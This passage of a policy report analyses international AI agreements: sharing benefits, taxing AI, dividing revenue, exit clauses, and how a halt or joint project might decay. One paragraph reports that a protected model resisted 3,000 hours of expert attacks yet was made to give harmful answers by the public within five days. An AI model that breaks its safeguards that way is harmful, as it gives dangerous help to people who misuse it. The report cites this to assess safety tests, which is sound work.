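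When the prize for winning is high, the deal works only if the gap between leader and follower is neither too small nor too large. A follower that is far behind cannot force the leader to bargain, and one that is nearly level would presumably rather race. By this logic, the United States would have more reason to share with China than with Kenya, and countries that could never race would gain nothing from a bargain based on the threat to do so.

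The benefits of AI are also easier to withdraw than those of nuclear power. A country keeps its reactor if relations with the supplier worsen, but most AI customers use a model that runs in somebody else's data centre, so the supplier can cut off their access. This would make an AI version of the bargain easier to police than the nuclear one, but also much easier for the supplier to break.

### What a halt can offer

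Under a halt, the only benefits to share are those of existing models and narrow AI. If the treaty also bans the largest existing models, as Miotti's would, only smaller models and narrow systems, such as those for medical imaging and fraud detection, remain.

Nearly 700 million people live in extreme poverty, and Dennis and colleagues note that slower progress could delay advances in health and education that poor countries particularly need. But AI that automates labour could also destroy the advantage many of these countries have in labour-intensive work, so they might lose less from a halt than it seems.

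Suppose advanced AI would make life 1.5 times as good in a rich country and three times as good in a poor one, while a catastrophe would leave both with nothing. The rich country should prefer a permanent halt if it puts the risk of catastrophe above one third, and the poor country only if it puts the risk above two thirds. A temporary halt only postpones the gains, so smaller risks would justify it, but the poor country would still be harder to persuade.

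The leading states could help by spending some of the money they save on wider access. The bridge powers' blueprint forecasts that the leading training run of 2028 will cost $6.6 billion, which would pay for a year of subscriptions at $20 a month for 27.5 million people. If the data centres stayed on, the chips that companies now use for training could serve those subscribers.

An agreement to halt advanced AI could also set out how states would divide the income from it if they ever lifted the halt. States might find this easier to agree on while nobody knows who will be ahead.

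### What a monopoly can promise

A sole project would control the most valuable AI in the world, so it could promise more benefits than any other arrangement. MAGIC would begin with narrow scientific tools, and Hausenloy and colleagues point out that sharing the resulting knowledge with one more country costs almost nothing. The members would therefore have little to fight about at first. Dividing the income would be harder if the project later built general systems that automated much of the economy.

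Under MacAskill's plan, published by Forethought, countries outside the project would also benefit if they remained in good standing. They would receive part of the profits, paid access to the models the project chose to open, the right to trade in products developed by AI, and a "fair share of newly-valuable resources". A country that broke the rules on good standing would lose all this and be barred from AI-related trade.

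Members would also be able to buy the most advanced chips. But most countries can already buy chips, so part of this benefit is the removal of a restriction that the project itself would impose. Dennis and colleagues warn of this tactic, in which a leading state introduces new trade controls and then offers to ease them in return for concessions.

The members would also vote on who is in good standing, so a country that had followed every rule could lose its income after a quarrel with the founders.

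Justen suggests treaties, outside oversight, agreed penalties and small reversible steps to make such promises more believable. Another suggestion is escrow, in which a third party holds valuable resources that a state forfeits if it breaks the deal. A version of this could solve the problem with cash in Stafford and Trager's model. The project would deposit several years of payments with the third party, which would release them annually while the recipient complied. This would prevent the project from taking the money back and the recipient from taking it all at once and then racing.

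Suppose a country is due to receive $2 billion a year from the project indefinitely, but thinks there is a one-in-five chance after each payment that the project will stop paying for good. Ignoring interest, the country should value these payments at only $10 billion in total. Five years of payments held in escrow would be worth the same if the country trusted the escrow holder.

These methods assume that someone can still penalize the project for breaking its word. Justen fears that a state close to a decisive advantage could abandon almost any commitment with few consequences, and that others would refuse to make deals with it once they expected this. A monopoly should therefore deliver as many benefits as it can before it has powerful AI, for example by building power grids and internet connections.

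### Open global investment

Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, proposes relying on property rights instead of a new treaty organisation. One or more companies would develop AGI under their home government's rules, and people, companies and governments around the world could buy shares. The model can start quickly because stock markets and company law already exist. Bostrom does not say whether one company or several would be better.

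In the most detailed version, a single American company sells three classes of shares, which earn the same profit per share but carry 1, 10 or 1,000 votes each. Anyone might buy the ordinary shares, while the other two classes could be reserved for founders and for citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI. No country could own more than perhaps 20%.

These votes could concentrate control among very few shareholders. Suppose 90% of the shares carry one vote each, 9.9% carry ten and 0.1% carry a thousand. Holders of the one-vote shares would receive 90% of the profits but cast only 31% of the votes. Holders of the thousand-vote shares would cast 35% of the votes while receiving 0.1% of the profits.

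Poor people can't afford many shares either. Bostrom answers by comparing the model with an American state project, which would exclude 95.8% of the world's population. He compares their Gini coefficients, which measure inequality from 0, when everyone has the same, to nearly 1, when one person has everything. He puts the coefficient at roughly 0.90 to 0.92 for share ownership worldwide and 0.96 for the state project, even if every American had an equal stake. That is a modest advantage over a very unequal alternative, whereas a fund that paid everyone in the world the same amount would score 0.

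Bostrom also hopes that wide ownership would protect the company from seizure, since rich and powerful people in many countries would lose money if it were seized. The home government would promise not to nationalise the company, which would keep some of its data centres abroad. Foreign governments could hold keys that, when used together, would shut down its American data centres.

Wealthy American shareholders would probably resist nationalisation, but they would have less reason to resist a law that took shares only from Chinese investors. Western governments froze much of Russia's foreign reserves in 2022, so China would have to consider that its shares might be worthless in the crisis it feared. Bostrom accepts that rivals would keep their own projects for now, and claims only that investment might make those projects a little less urgent. The United States could still refuse to export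 the company's best systems, in which case China would receive dividends without access to those systems.

### Several projects and the poorest states

Competing companies spread access to AI without a treaty because they want customers. Dennis and colleagues report that by early 2025 ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude were available in most countries, and that people in more than 150 countries had downloaded Meta's Llama 2. Benefit sharing may be redundant if prices keep falling. The Tony Blair Institute's *Open-source AI critical for middle powers’ global standing* (2026) argues that Britain, Japan and European countries should support open-source AI instead of trying to build their own ChatGPT.

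A country with several suppliers is also harder to coerce. If an American company cuts it off, it can turn to a Chinese one. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, observe that rivalry between the United States and China strongly influences how the benefits spread. The rivalry gives both governments a reason to share them, but mainly with countries that can offer customers, minerals or diplomatic support.

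Nobody is responsible for a country that offers none of these. The sums offered have also been small. The American export bank approved nearly $8 million to finance foreign purchases of American AI between January 2020 and September 2023. A licensing regime could fill this gap by requiring every licensed developer to pay into a common fund.

### Taxing profits or use

Companies are unlikely to fill such a fund voluntarily. Under one proposal, the Windfall Clause, AI developers would promise in advance to give away part of any profits above a very high threshold. OpenAI similarly began by capping its investors' returns, with the excess going to a nonprofit. By early 2025 it was reportedly planning to drop the cap to attract investment.

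Governments could tax AI profits instead and pass on the revenue as foreign aid. But in 2023, only five of 31 wealthy donor countries met the UN's aid target of 0.7% of national income. Dennis and colleagues also discuss a multilateral fund, and a public body that would own shares in AI companies and distribute the dividends. That body's income would rise with the companies' value, and so probably with the disruption that AI causes.

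A tax on the use of AI would work more like a sales tax. Suppose the world spends $1 trillion a year on AI services and the providers make $200 billion in profit. Raising $100 billion would take a 50% tax on profits or a 10% tax on use. If competition then cut profits to $50 billion while sales stayed the same, even a 100% tax on profits would raise only $50 billion, but the 10% tax on use would still raise $100 billion.

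A tax on profits suits a monopoly better, while a tax on use suits several competing projects and could also apply to existing services during a halt. Providers already meter use to bill for it, and companies find it harder to hide sales than to shift profits abroad. But a tax on use raises prices for everyone, including clinics in poor countries, and doesn't reach people who run open models on their own computers.

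Governments would also have to pool the revenue. If a poor country accounted for 0.1% of the world's spending on AI, its 10% tax would raise just $100 million, mostly from its own citizens and businesses.

### Dividing $100 billion

Suppose a regime has 50 members and $100 billion a year to divide. One medium-sized member has contributed 1% of the capital and has 2.5% of the members' combined population. It gets $1 billion if shares are proportional to capital, $2 billion if every state gets the same, and $2.5 billion if shares are proportional to population. The table adds three other invented members.

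| Member | Share of capital | Share of population | By capital | By state | By population |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium-sized country | 1% | 2.5% | $1 billion | $2 billion | $2.5 billion |
| Technology leader | 40% | 4% | $40 billion | $2 billion | $4 billion |
| Poor, populous country | 2% | 25% | $2 billion | $2 billion | $25 billion |
| Small island state | 0.01% | 0.02% | $10 million | $2 billion | $20 million |

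Only dividing the benefits by capital gives the leader much reason to stay. Dividing them by population is best for the populous country, which may one day be able to build its own AI. Equal shares give the island far more per person than the other states, but the island may have cheap electricity and a government willing to host a hidden data centre, so the others could benefit from guaranteeing each state a minimum payment.

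Dividing the money partly by capital and partly by MacAskill's rule for his reserved shares might keep more countries in the regime, but the leader and a medium-sized country could both still do better to leave. Suppose two thirds of the money follows capital and the rest follows MacAskill's rule, half by state and half by population. A leader that could make $30 billion a year outside the regime would get $27.7 billion inside it, and a medium-sized country that could make $1.5 billion outside would get $1.4 billion.

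No other mixture of these two parts works either. The leader stays only if at least 73% of the money is divided according to capital, and the medium-sized country stays only if at most 60% is. With $110 billion to share, however, the two-thirds split gives them $30.4 billion and $1.56 billion, and both stay. No formula can therefore keep all the members unless cooperation produces more than they could earn separately. The regime could also offer the medium-sized country cheap access to AI or a seat on the board, which it might value more than the missing $100 million.

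MacAskill's own plan would apply the half-and-half rule to only 10% of the equity. If the 50 countries in this example were the only ones in good standing, the medium-sized country would get $225 million from that 10% and would have to buy shares to earn more. That may be enough to get it to follow the rules, but it probably wouldn't feel like a partner.

### Does sharing access spread danger?

The danger depends on what states share. If a provider runs the model itself, it can watch for misuse, filter answers and close accounts. Justen lists further precautions, such as offering narrow models, limiting speed, or sharing systems one to three generations old. But an older model is safer only if it lacks the dangerous ability, and a customer may be able to use its answers to help train another model. Sharing the model weights would remove all these controls.

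A regime that pays its members in cash still needs a chip register, because they can use the money to buy chips. At 2025 prices, the medium-sized country's $1 billion would buy about 32,000 H100s.

Sharing can also speed up a race. In the model in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a follower that is moderately hostile or not very capable uses a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader. Help that closes the gap could remove this restraint. The case for sharing discoveries in *The IAEA Solution* is different because the follower gives up the dangerous line of research in return. Sharing without such a condition, or without any way to check that it is met, could be worse than not sharing.

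The safeguards that protect the provider can also make the offer less attractive to the recipient, because monitored chips and restricted models leave a country less free to build what it wants. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework*, an Oxford paper by Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2025), treats redistribution, technology transfer and the non-proliferation of dangerous capabilities as parts of a single framework. That seems sensible, because a state that accepts limits on its own AI has a stronger claim to payment than one that only asks for help.

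Sharing some AI tools, such as those that defend against cyberattacks or detect disease outbreaks, also protects the state that shares them. States could start with these tools even where trust is low. The United States already shares satellite-tracking data with China to prevent collisions in orbit.

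## Changing the number, leaving the agreement and what happens if it fails

Inspections and payments sustain an agreement only while its limits make sense to the members, and the right number of advanced AI projects may change. If researchers learned to build superintelligence safely, a halt would no longer serve its purpose. If a licensed developer caused a disaster, governments might want to stop all the other developers too.

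| Change | Who would decide | Who would gain by blocking it |
|---|---|---|
| From a halt to one joint project | The United States and China, by consensus, under the strictest halt treaty | Whichever of them expected less control over the project, or already had a covert one |
| From a monopoly to several projects | Two thirds of the votes, under the Intelsat-style plan | The United States, which would own 52% of the monopoly |
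| From several projects to a halt | Each government under certification; the United States and China under Plan A | The leading country and its companies |

The effect of a veto depends on what happens when the members disagree. Under the strictest halt treaty, the halt continues until both governments agree to lift it, so either government can keep it in place with a veto. If the treaty instead lapsed every five years unless both governments renewed it, either government could end the halt with a veto.

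Under the Intelsat-style plan, the United States alone could keep the monopoly closed. Some smaller members might support this, since they would share the monopoly's profits and have no AI company of their own to promote. Opening a monopoly is also hard to undo, because nobody can recall model weights once they are public.

Plan A has the simplest route from several projects to none. The United States and China raise the capability ceiling together, so either could presumably freeze it by refusing to raise it further. A freeze would not switch off existing models, including those that had caused the alarm. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute doubts that Plan A would work as written, but thinks it might produce evidence that persuades leaders to take an "off-ramp" to a full halt. He also thinks people would probably ignore the evidence and carry on, according to *Introduction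 for and Reactions to Plan A*.

### How should a halt end?

Lennart Finke's *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, a workshop paper from July 2026, is about when states should loosen their limits on AI. Finke assumes that China and the members of NATO have signed a compute cap like the one in the strictest halt treaty. In this scenario, some states outside the agreement have much less ability to build frontier AI, but enough to matter. The signatories cannot switch off each other's chips, so they comply mainly to protect their reputations. Finke also assumes that the United States is about seven months ahead of China, and that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s but expect it to raise economic growth substantially.

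In this setting, states can loosen the agreement by raising the cap in steps. Raising it high enough would amount to ending the agreement.

Finke looked for precedents in arms control treaties (including START and the nuclear, biological and naval treaties discussed earlier) and in the agreements on climate change and the ozone layer. None of them sets criteria for deciding that the treaty has achieved its purpose and can end. Their exit terms mostly cover a state that wants to leave before then. Such criteria matter more for an AI halt that most of its designers consider temporary than for a ban on biological weapons, which nobody expects to lift.

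Finke judges possible relaxation conditions by four criteria, in this order of importance:

1. Accuracy: states can meet the condition only when the danger has really fallen, even if companies try to game it.
2. Sovereignty: a state that changes its mind has a plausible way out, so it is less tempted to cheat.
3. Verifiability: everyone can tell whether the condition has been met.
4. Precedent: similar conditions have worked in other treaties.

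The order depends on what governments believe. The more they fear AI, the less they should care about the last three criteria. The more they expect to gain from AI, the more accuracy matters, because an unnecessary delay costs them more. Finke grades seven options:

| Condition for loosening the limits | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
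| A fixed term runs out | Low | Medium | High | High |
| A state withdraws over extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A global AI project exists | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Enough progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| The parties specify the condition later | Not graded | High | Not graded | Medium |

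Progress in safety does best on the most important criterion, but there is no agreed way to measure it. A council of experts could estimate the chance of a catastrophe over the next 25 years with and without the agreement. Governments might not accept the estimate, since they may worry more about unemployment than the experts do, or be more willing to take risks.

The council could instead judge whether researchers had solved particular problems, such as proving mathematically that a system cannot produce harmful output, explaining everything a model does in terms people understand, or building a model that withstands determined attempts to misuse it. Finke gives an example of how a test of the last kind can mislead. Testers spent about 3,000 hours attacking one protected system, and none got it to give harmful answers in all ten test cases. When the developers opened a challenge to the public,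 several people did so within five days. Finke does not recommend any of these tests as sufficient.

A fixed term is much simpler, but companies that expect the limits to expire can spend the last year preparing to race. They would also know when to lobby against renewal.

The "medium" rating for accuracy looks generous for a condition based on incidents. As Finke concedes, an absence of accidents with today's models is weak evidence about more powerful ones. Someone who wanted to prolong the halt could also cause incidents deliberately. One database recorded 370 AI incidents in 2025 and attributed 211 of them to malicious actors, so states would have to argue about how many were acceptable.

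Scher and colleagues make a global project one of their conditions for ending the halt, along with strong controls on misuse and proliferation and a consensus that alignment methods work. It is easy to see whether such a project exists. But if a particular state has to join, that state can keep the halt in force by staying out. The project would still have to decide when it was safe to build more capable AI.

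If the agreement set no conditions for leaving, the parties could still leave in some cases. Under international treaty law, a state normally cannot leave a treaty that has no exit clause unless all parties consent or the treaty implies a right to leave. A fundamental and unforeseen change of circumstances can be an exception, and Finke thinks an outside state with a realistic chance of overtaking the signatories might qualify.

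### Five years to agree on the conditions

Finke recommends starting the limits immediately and giving a new organisation five years to propose conditions for loosening them. The conditions must cover AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic effects on society. If the parties cannot agree on them in time, they can extend the agreement by two years or end it.

The model for this is the 1985 Vienna Convention, in which states promised to study damage to the ozone layer. Two years later they agreed on binding limits in the Montreal Protocol. Finke reverses the order because AI develops too fast for states to do the research first.

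The weakness is that a state wanting to resume development can create a deadlock by rejecting every proposed condition, then refuse the extension. Finke suggests that the consent of only some signatories could be enough, but the United States and China would each insist on being among them. If the limits continued after a deadlock, a state could no longer escape them by stalling, but governments that wanted a way out would be less willing to sign.

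Five years may also be too long unless states limit chip production, because the pause in Gan's model stops being worthwhile before month 19.

### Why four months' notice?

Under Finke's plan, a state could also leave early because of extraordinary events, with four months' notice. The notice period is based on a scenario in which an outside state gets enough chips for a training run at the cap and starts to build a data centre. The signatories need to be free to respond before that state catches up.

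Finke assumes that the cap is roughly what a single American data centre contributes to a frontier training run. The fastest planned schedule for building such a one-gigawatt data centre is 12 months, but one company completed a frontier facility in about four. A signatory that had to wait longer than four months might fall behind. Four months is fairly short by the standards of international agreements, at the 28th percentile in a study of 86.

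The answer depends on the cap. Under the halt treaties' cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, 100 H100s could complete a run at the limit in about four months, and housing them would not require a gigawatt data centre. Finke acknowledges that faster construction at the smallest restricted scale would shorten the period.

The scenario also assumes that the danger comes from outside the agreement. If the danger is instead the state that leaves, the other members will want as much warning as possible. They could require inspectors to stay and the limits to apply until the notice period ends, and let the members jointly shorten that period if an outsider began to build frontier AI. If no outsider could develop frontier AI, Finke would not include a withdrawal clause.

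### Is a halt without an exit plan flawed?

Supporters of Plan A often object that a halt has no plausible ending. They expect it to collapse before anyone can end it properly. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* adds that this might happen when relations between the great powers are even worse.

Scott Alexander gives a rough deadline in Astral Codex Ten. The AI Futures Project calculates that China would need somewhat more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage if it hid 1.5% of its compute. Alexander adds that the risk from AI should fall as safety research advances, while the risks of nuclear war and engineered pandemics, which AI might help to prevent, keep adding up. He expects further delay to start doing more harm than good after decades rather than centuries.

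Supporters of a halt reply that the strictest treaty does have an exit, because it creates a body that can change the limits once somebody makes a credible case that a system is safe. They would rather let people who have seen that evidence set the criteria. They also doubt that Plan A has a better exit, since it too depends on officials becoming confident about alignment. A ban on new models until there is a strong consensus is also simpler than repeatedly judging which models are safe enough, as Plan A requires.

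The AI Futures Project's side answers that a halt becomes something like Plan A as soon as the body starts approving new models. This seems right. The remaining dispute is about the first few years, and about whether models strong enough to help much with alignment research would be too dangerous to use.

People who favour a halt also disagree about what should end it. Larsen lists several possibilities: progress in alignment, lie detectors, human uploads (digital copies of people's minds) and people with enhanced intelligence. Some of these could take far longer than others. Aguirre has argued that certain levels of AI should never exist, which would make a halt on those levels permanent.

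The lack of a technical test is only a minor flaw, because nobody could write a reliable one today, but it would be more serious to have no procedure for deciding. The strictest halt treaty has such a procedure, but it lets either of two governments prolong the halt for reasons unrelated to safety.

### How states have left other treaties

| Treaty | Notice required | Who has left |
|---|---|---|
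| Washington Naval Treaty | Two years, after a minimum of about 14 | Japan, which ended the treaty for everyone |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | Three months | North Korea |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | Six months | United States |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Three months | Nobody |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | Twelve months, or longer for a state at war | Nobody |
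| Paris Agreement on climate change | One year, after a minimum of three | United States, twice |

(Finke's paper gives six months for the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but Article X of the treaty requires three.)

In 1993, North Korea gave notice that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, then changed its mind before the notice ran out. It announced its withdrawal again in 2003, citing hostile American policy and a resolution by the International Atomic Energy Agency. Many members do not recognise the withdrawal, and the United States still considers North Korea to be in violation of the treaty. North Korea nonetheless tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. A member of an AI agreement could similarly keep its chips and engineers, collect the benefits of membership, and leave once it was ready to race. An exit clause should therefore specify what a departing state must shut down or give back.

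The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 under its withdrawal clause, which allowed a country to leave if it judged that extraordinary events had jeopardised its "supreme interests". President George W. Bush argued that the treaty hindered defences against terrorists and rogue states, and that the world had changed since the Soviet collapse. If a gradual change in politics counts as an extraordinary event, a government could probably leave an AI agreement over a promising new algorithm or a rival's economic growth.

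Chatham House, a British research institute, dates the decline of nuclear arms control between the United States and Russia from that withdrawal. One exit can quickly lead to others. When Russia left a treaty limiting conventional forces in Europe in November 2023, NATO countries soon suspended their own obligations, according to Time.

The treaty on intermediate-range missiles ended more slowly. The United States withdrew in 2019, but Russia officially observed its own limits on deploying these missiles for six more years before dropping them, according to PBS's *With only one nuclear arms pact left between the U.S. and Russia*. The Strategist's *Weakening nuclear arms control increases risks of crisis escalation* warns that the missiles leave leaders less time to decide how to respond in a crisis. Informal restraint could outlast an AI agreement too, but it would help less if a few months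 of secret training were enough to get ahead.

A notice period covers only states that leave formally. Russia suspended its participation in New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian nuclear arsenals, in 2023 without withdrawing, and the treaty expired in 2026. Messmer (2026) writes in *Avoiding a new nuclear arms race* that over the past 20 years the United States and Russia have both ignored, suspended, left or violated a wide range of arms control treaties, and let others expire without a replacement.

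### How an AI deal might decay

One *AI 2040* author estimates a roughly 35–40% chance, with a wide margin of error, that a deal to slow or pause AI would end or become much less effective within five years. Each outcome accounts for about half of that chance.

If the risk were the same every year, it would be about 9% a year, and the deal would have around a 39% chance of still being in good shape after ten years and 6% after thirty. The real risk might fall as governments got used to inspections, or rise as training became cheaper. Still, the estimate is discouraging for a halt that needs decades, and not reassuring for Plan A, which needs about one decade. The same author guesses that a halt would decline faster than Plan A, because better AI could help build technology that stabilises a deal, but is not confident about this.

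An agreement that weakens without ending could be worse for honest members than one that collapses openly. Suppose a government bars inspectors from one military site, then reports its chips late, then stops sharing logs from a few data centres. None of these steps seems worth ending the agreement over, so the other members keep to their own limits while the violator gains an advantage. After a formal exit, they would at least know they had to respond.

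### What a failed agreement leaves behind

If a halt fails, the main danger is the computing power that accumulated during it. Even while training new models is banned, people will want more chips to run the existing ones. If the world's stock doubled every six months, as Gan assumes, it would be 64 times larger after three years. The AI Futures Project estimates that every tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion five times faster. At that rate, an explosion that would have taken a year before the halt would then take about 20 days. Larsen gives a range of 3.5 to 8 for this speed-up, which implies 9 to 38 days.

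Limiting chip production would avoid most of this. Destroying the existing chips and factories would avoid even more of it, but a covert project with 100,000 chips could then be the most powerful in the world, and it would benefit from every year governments spent arguing about how to restart.

The AI Futures Project warns that if a single developer succeeded in aligning superintelligence, a tiny group of people, or one person, could control the only such systems in the world for some months. An international project with a monopoly is supposed to prevent this by dividing control, but if the host seized the project, it would be in the same position as that developer. It might have no competitors, because the companies that could have competed would have merged into the project or closed.

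The members could also fall out and take copies of the weights home. The world would then go directly from one project to several that were almost equally advanced, and in the race models, the temptation to cut corners is strongest when projects are that close. Countries that had closed their own laboratories and got no copy would be further behind than before they joined. The founding treaty could require the project to destroy its newest model if the members split up, but nobody could prove that no copies remained.

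The world changes least if a licensing system fails. The companies would keep training models, but with fewer rules, much as they do in 2026. Governments could also rebuild the system one market at a time.

Plan A could fail far more violently, because compute is estimated to grow about 10,000-fold by 2040. By the same estimate, an intelligence explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would then take about 14 hours. Forethought points out that a violator could also start almost immediately to use published algorithms that the parties had banned as too dangerous. Dozens of companies would have the necessary compute, so each might start for fear that another was about to.

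How much harm a failed deal could do depends on how dangerous AI would have been without one. Forethought argues that if an intelligence explosion was already 99% likely to cause human extinction, making it a hundred times faster could hardly make things worse. But if the risk of extinction was only 10%, and a shortage of compute would have prevented an explosion altogether, a deal that failed after compute had built up for ten years could leave the world in much more danger than having no deal.
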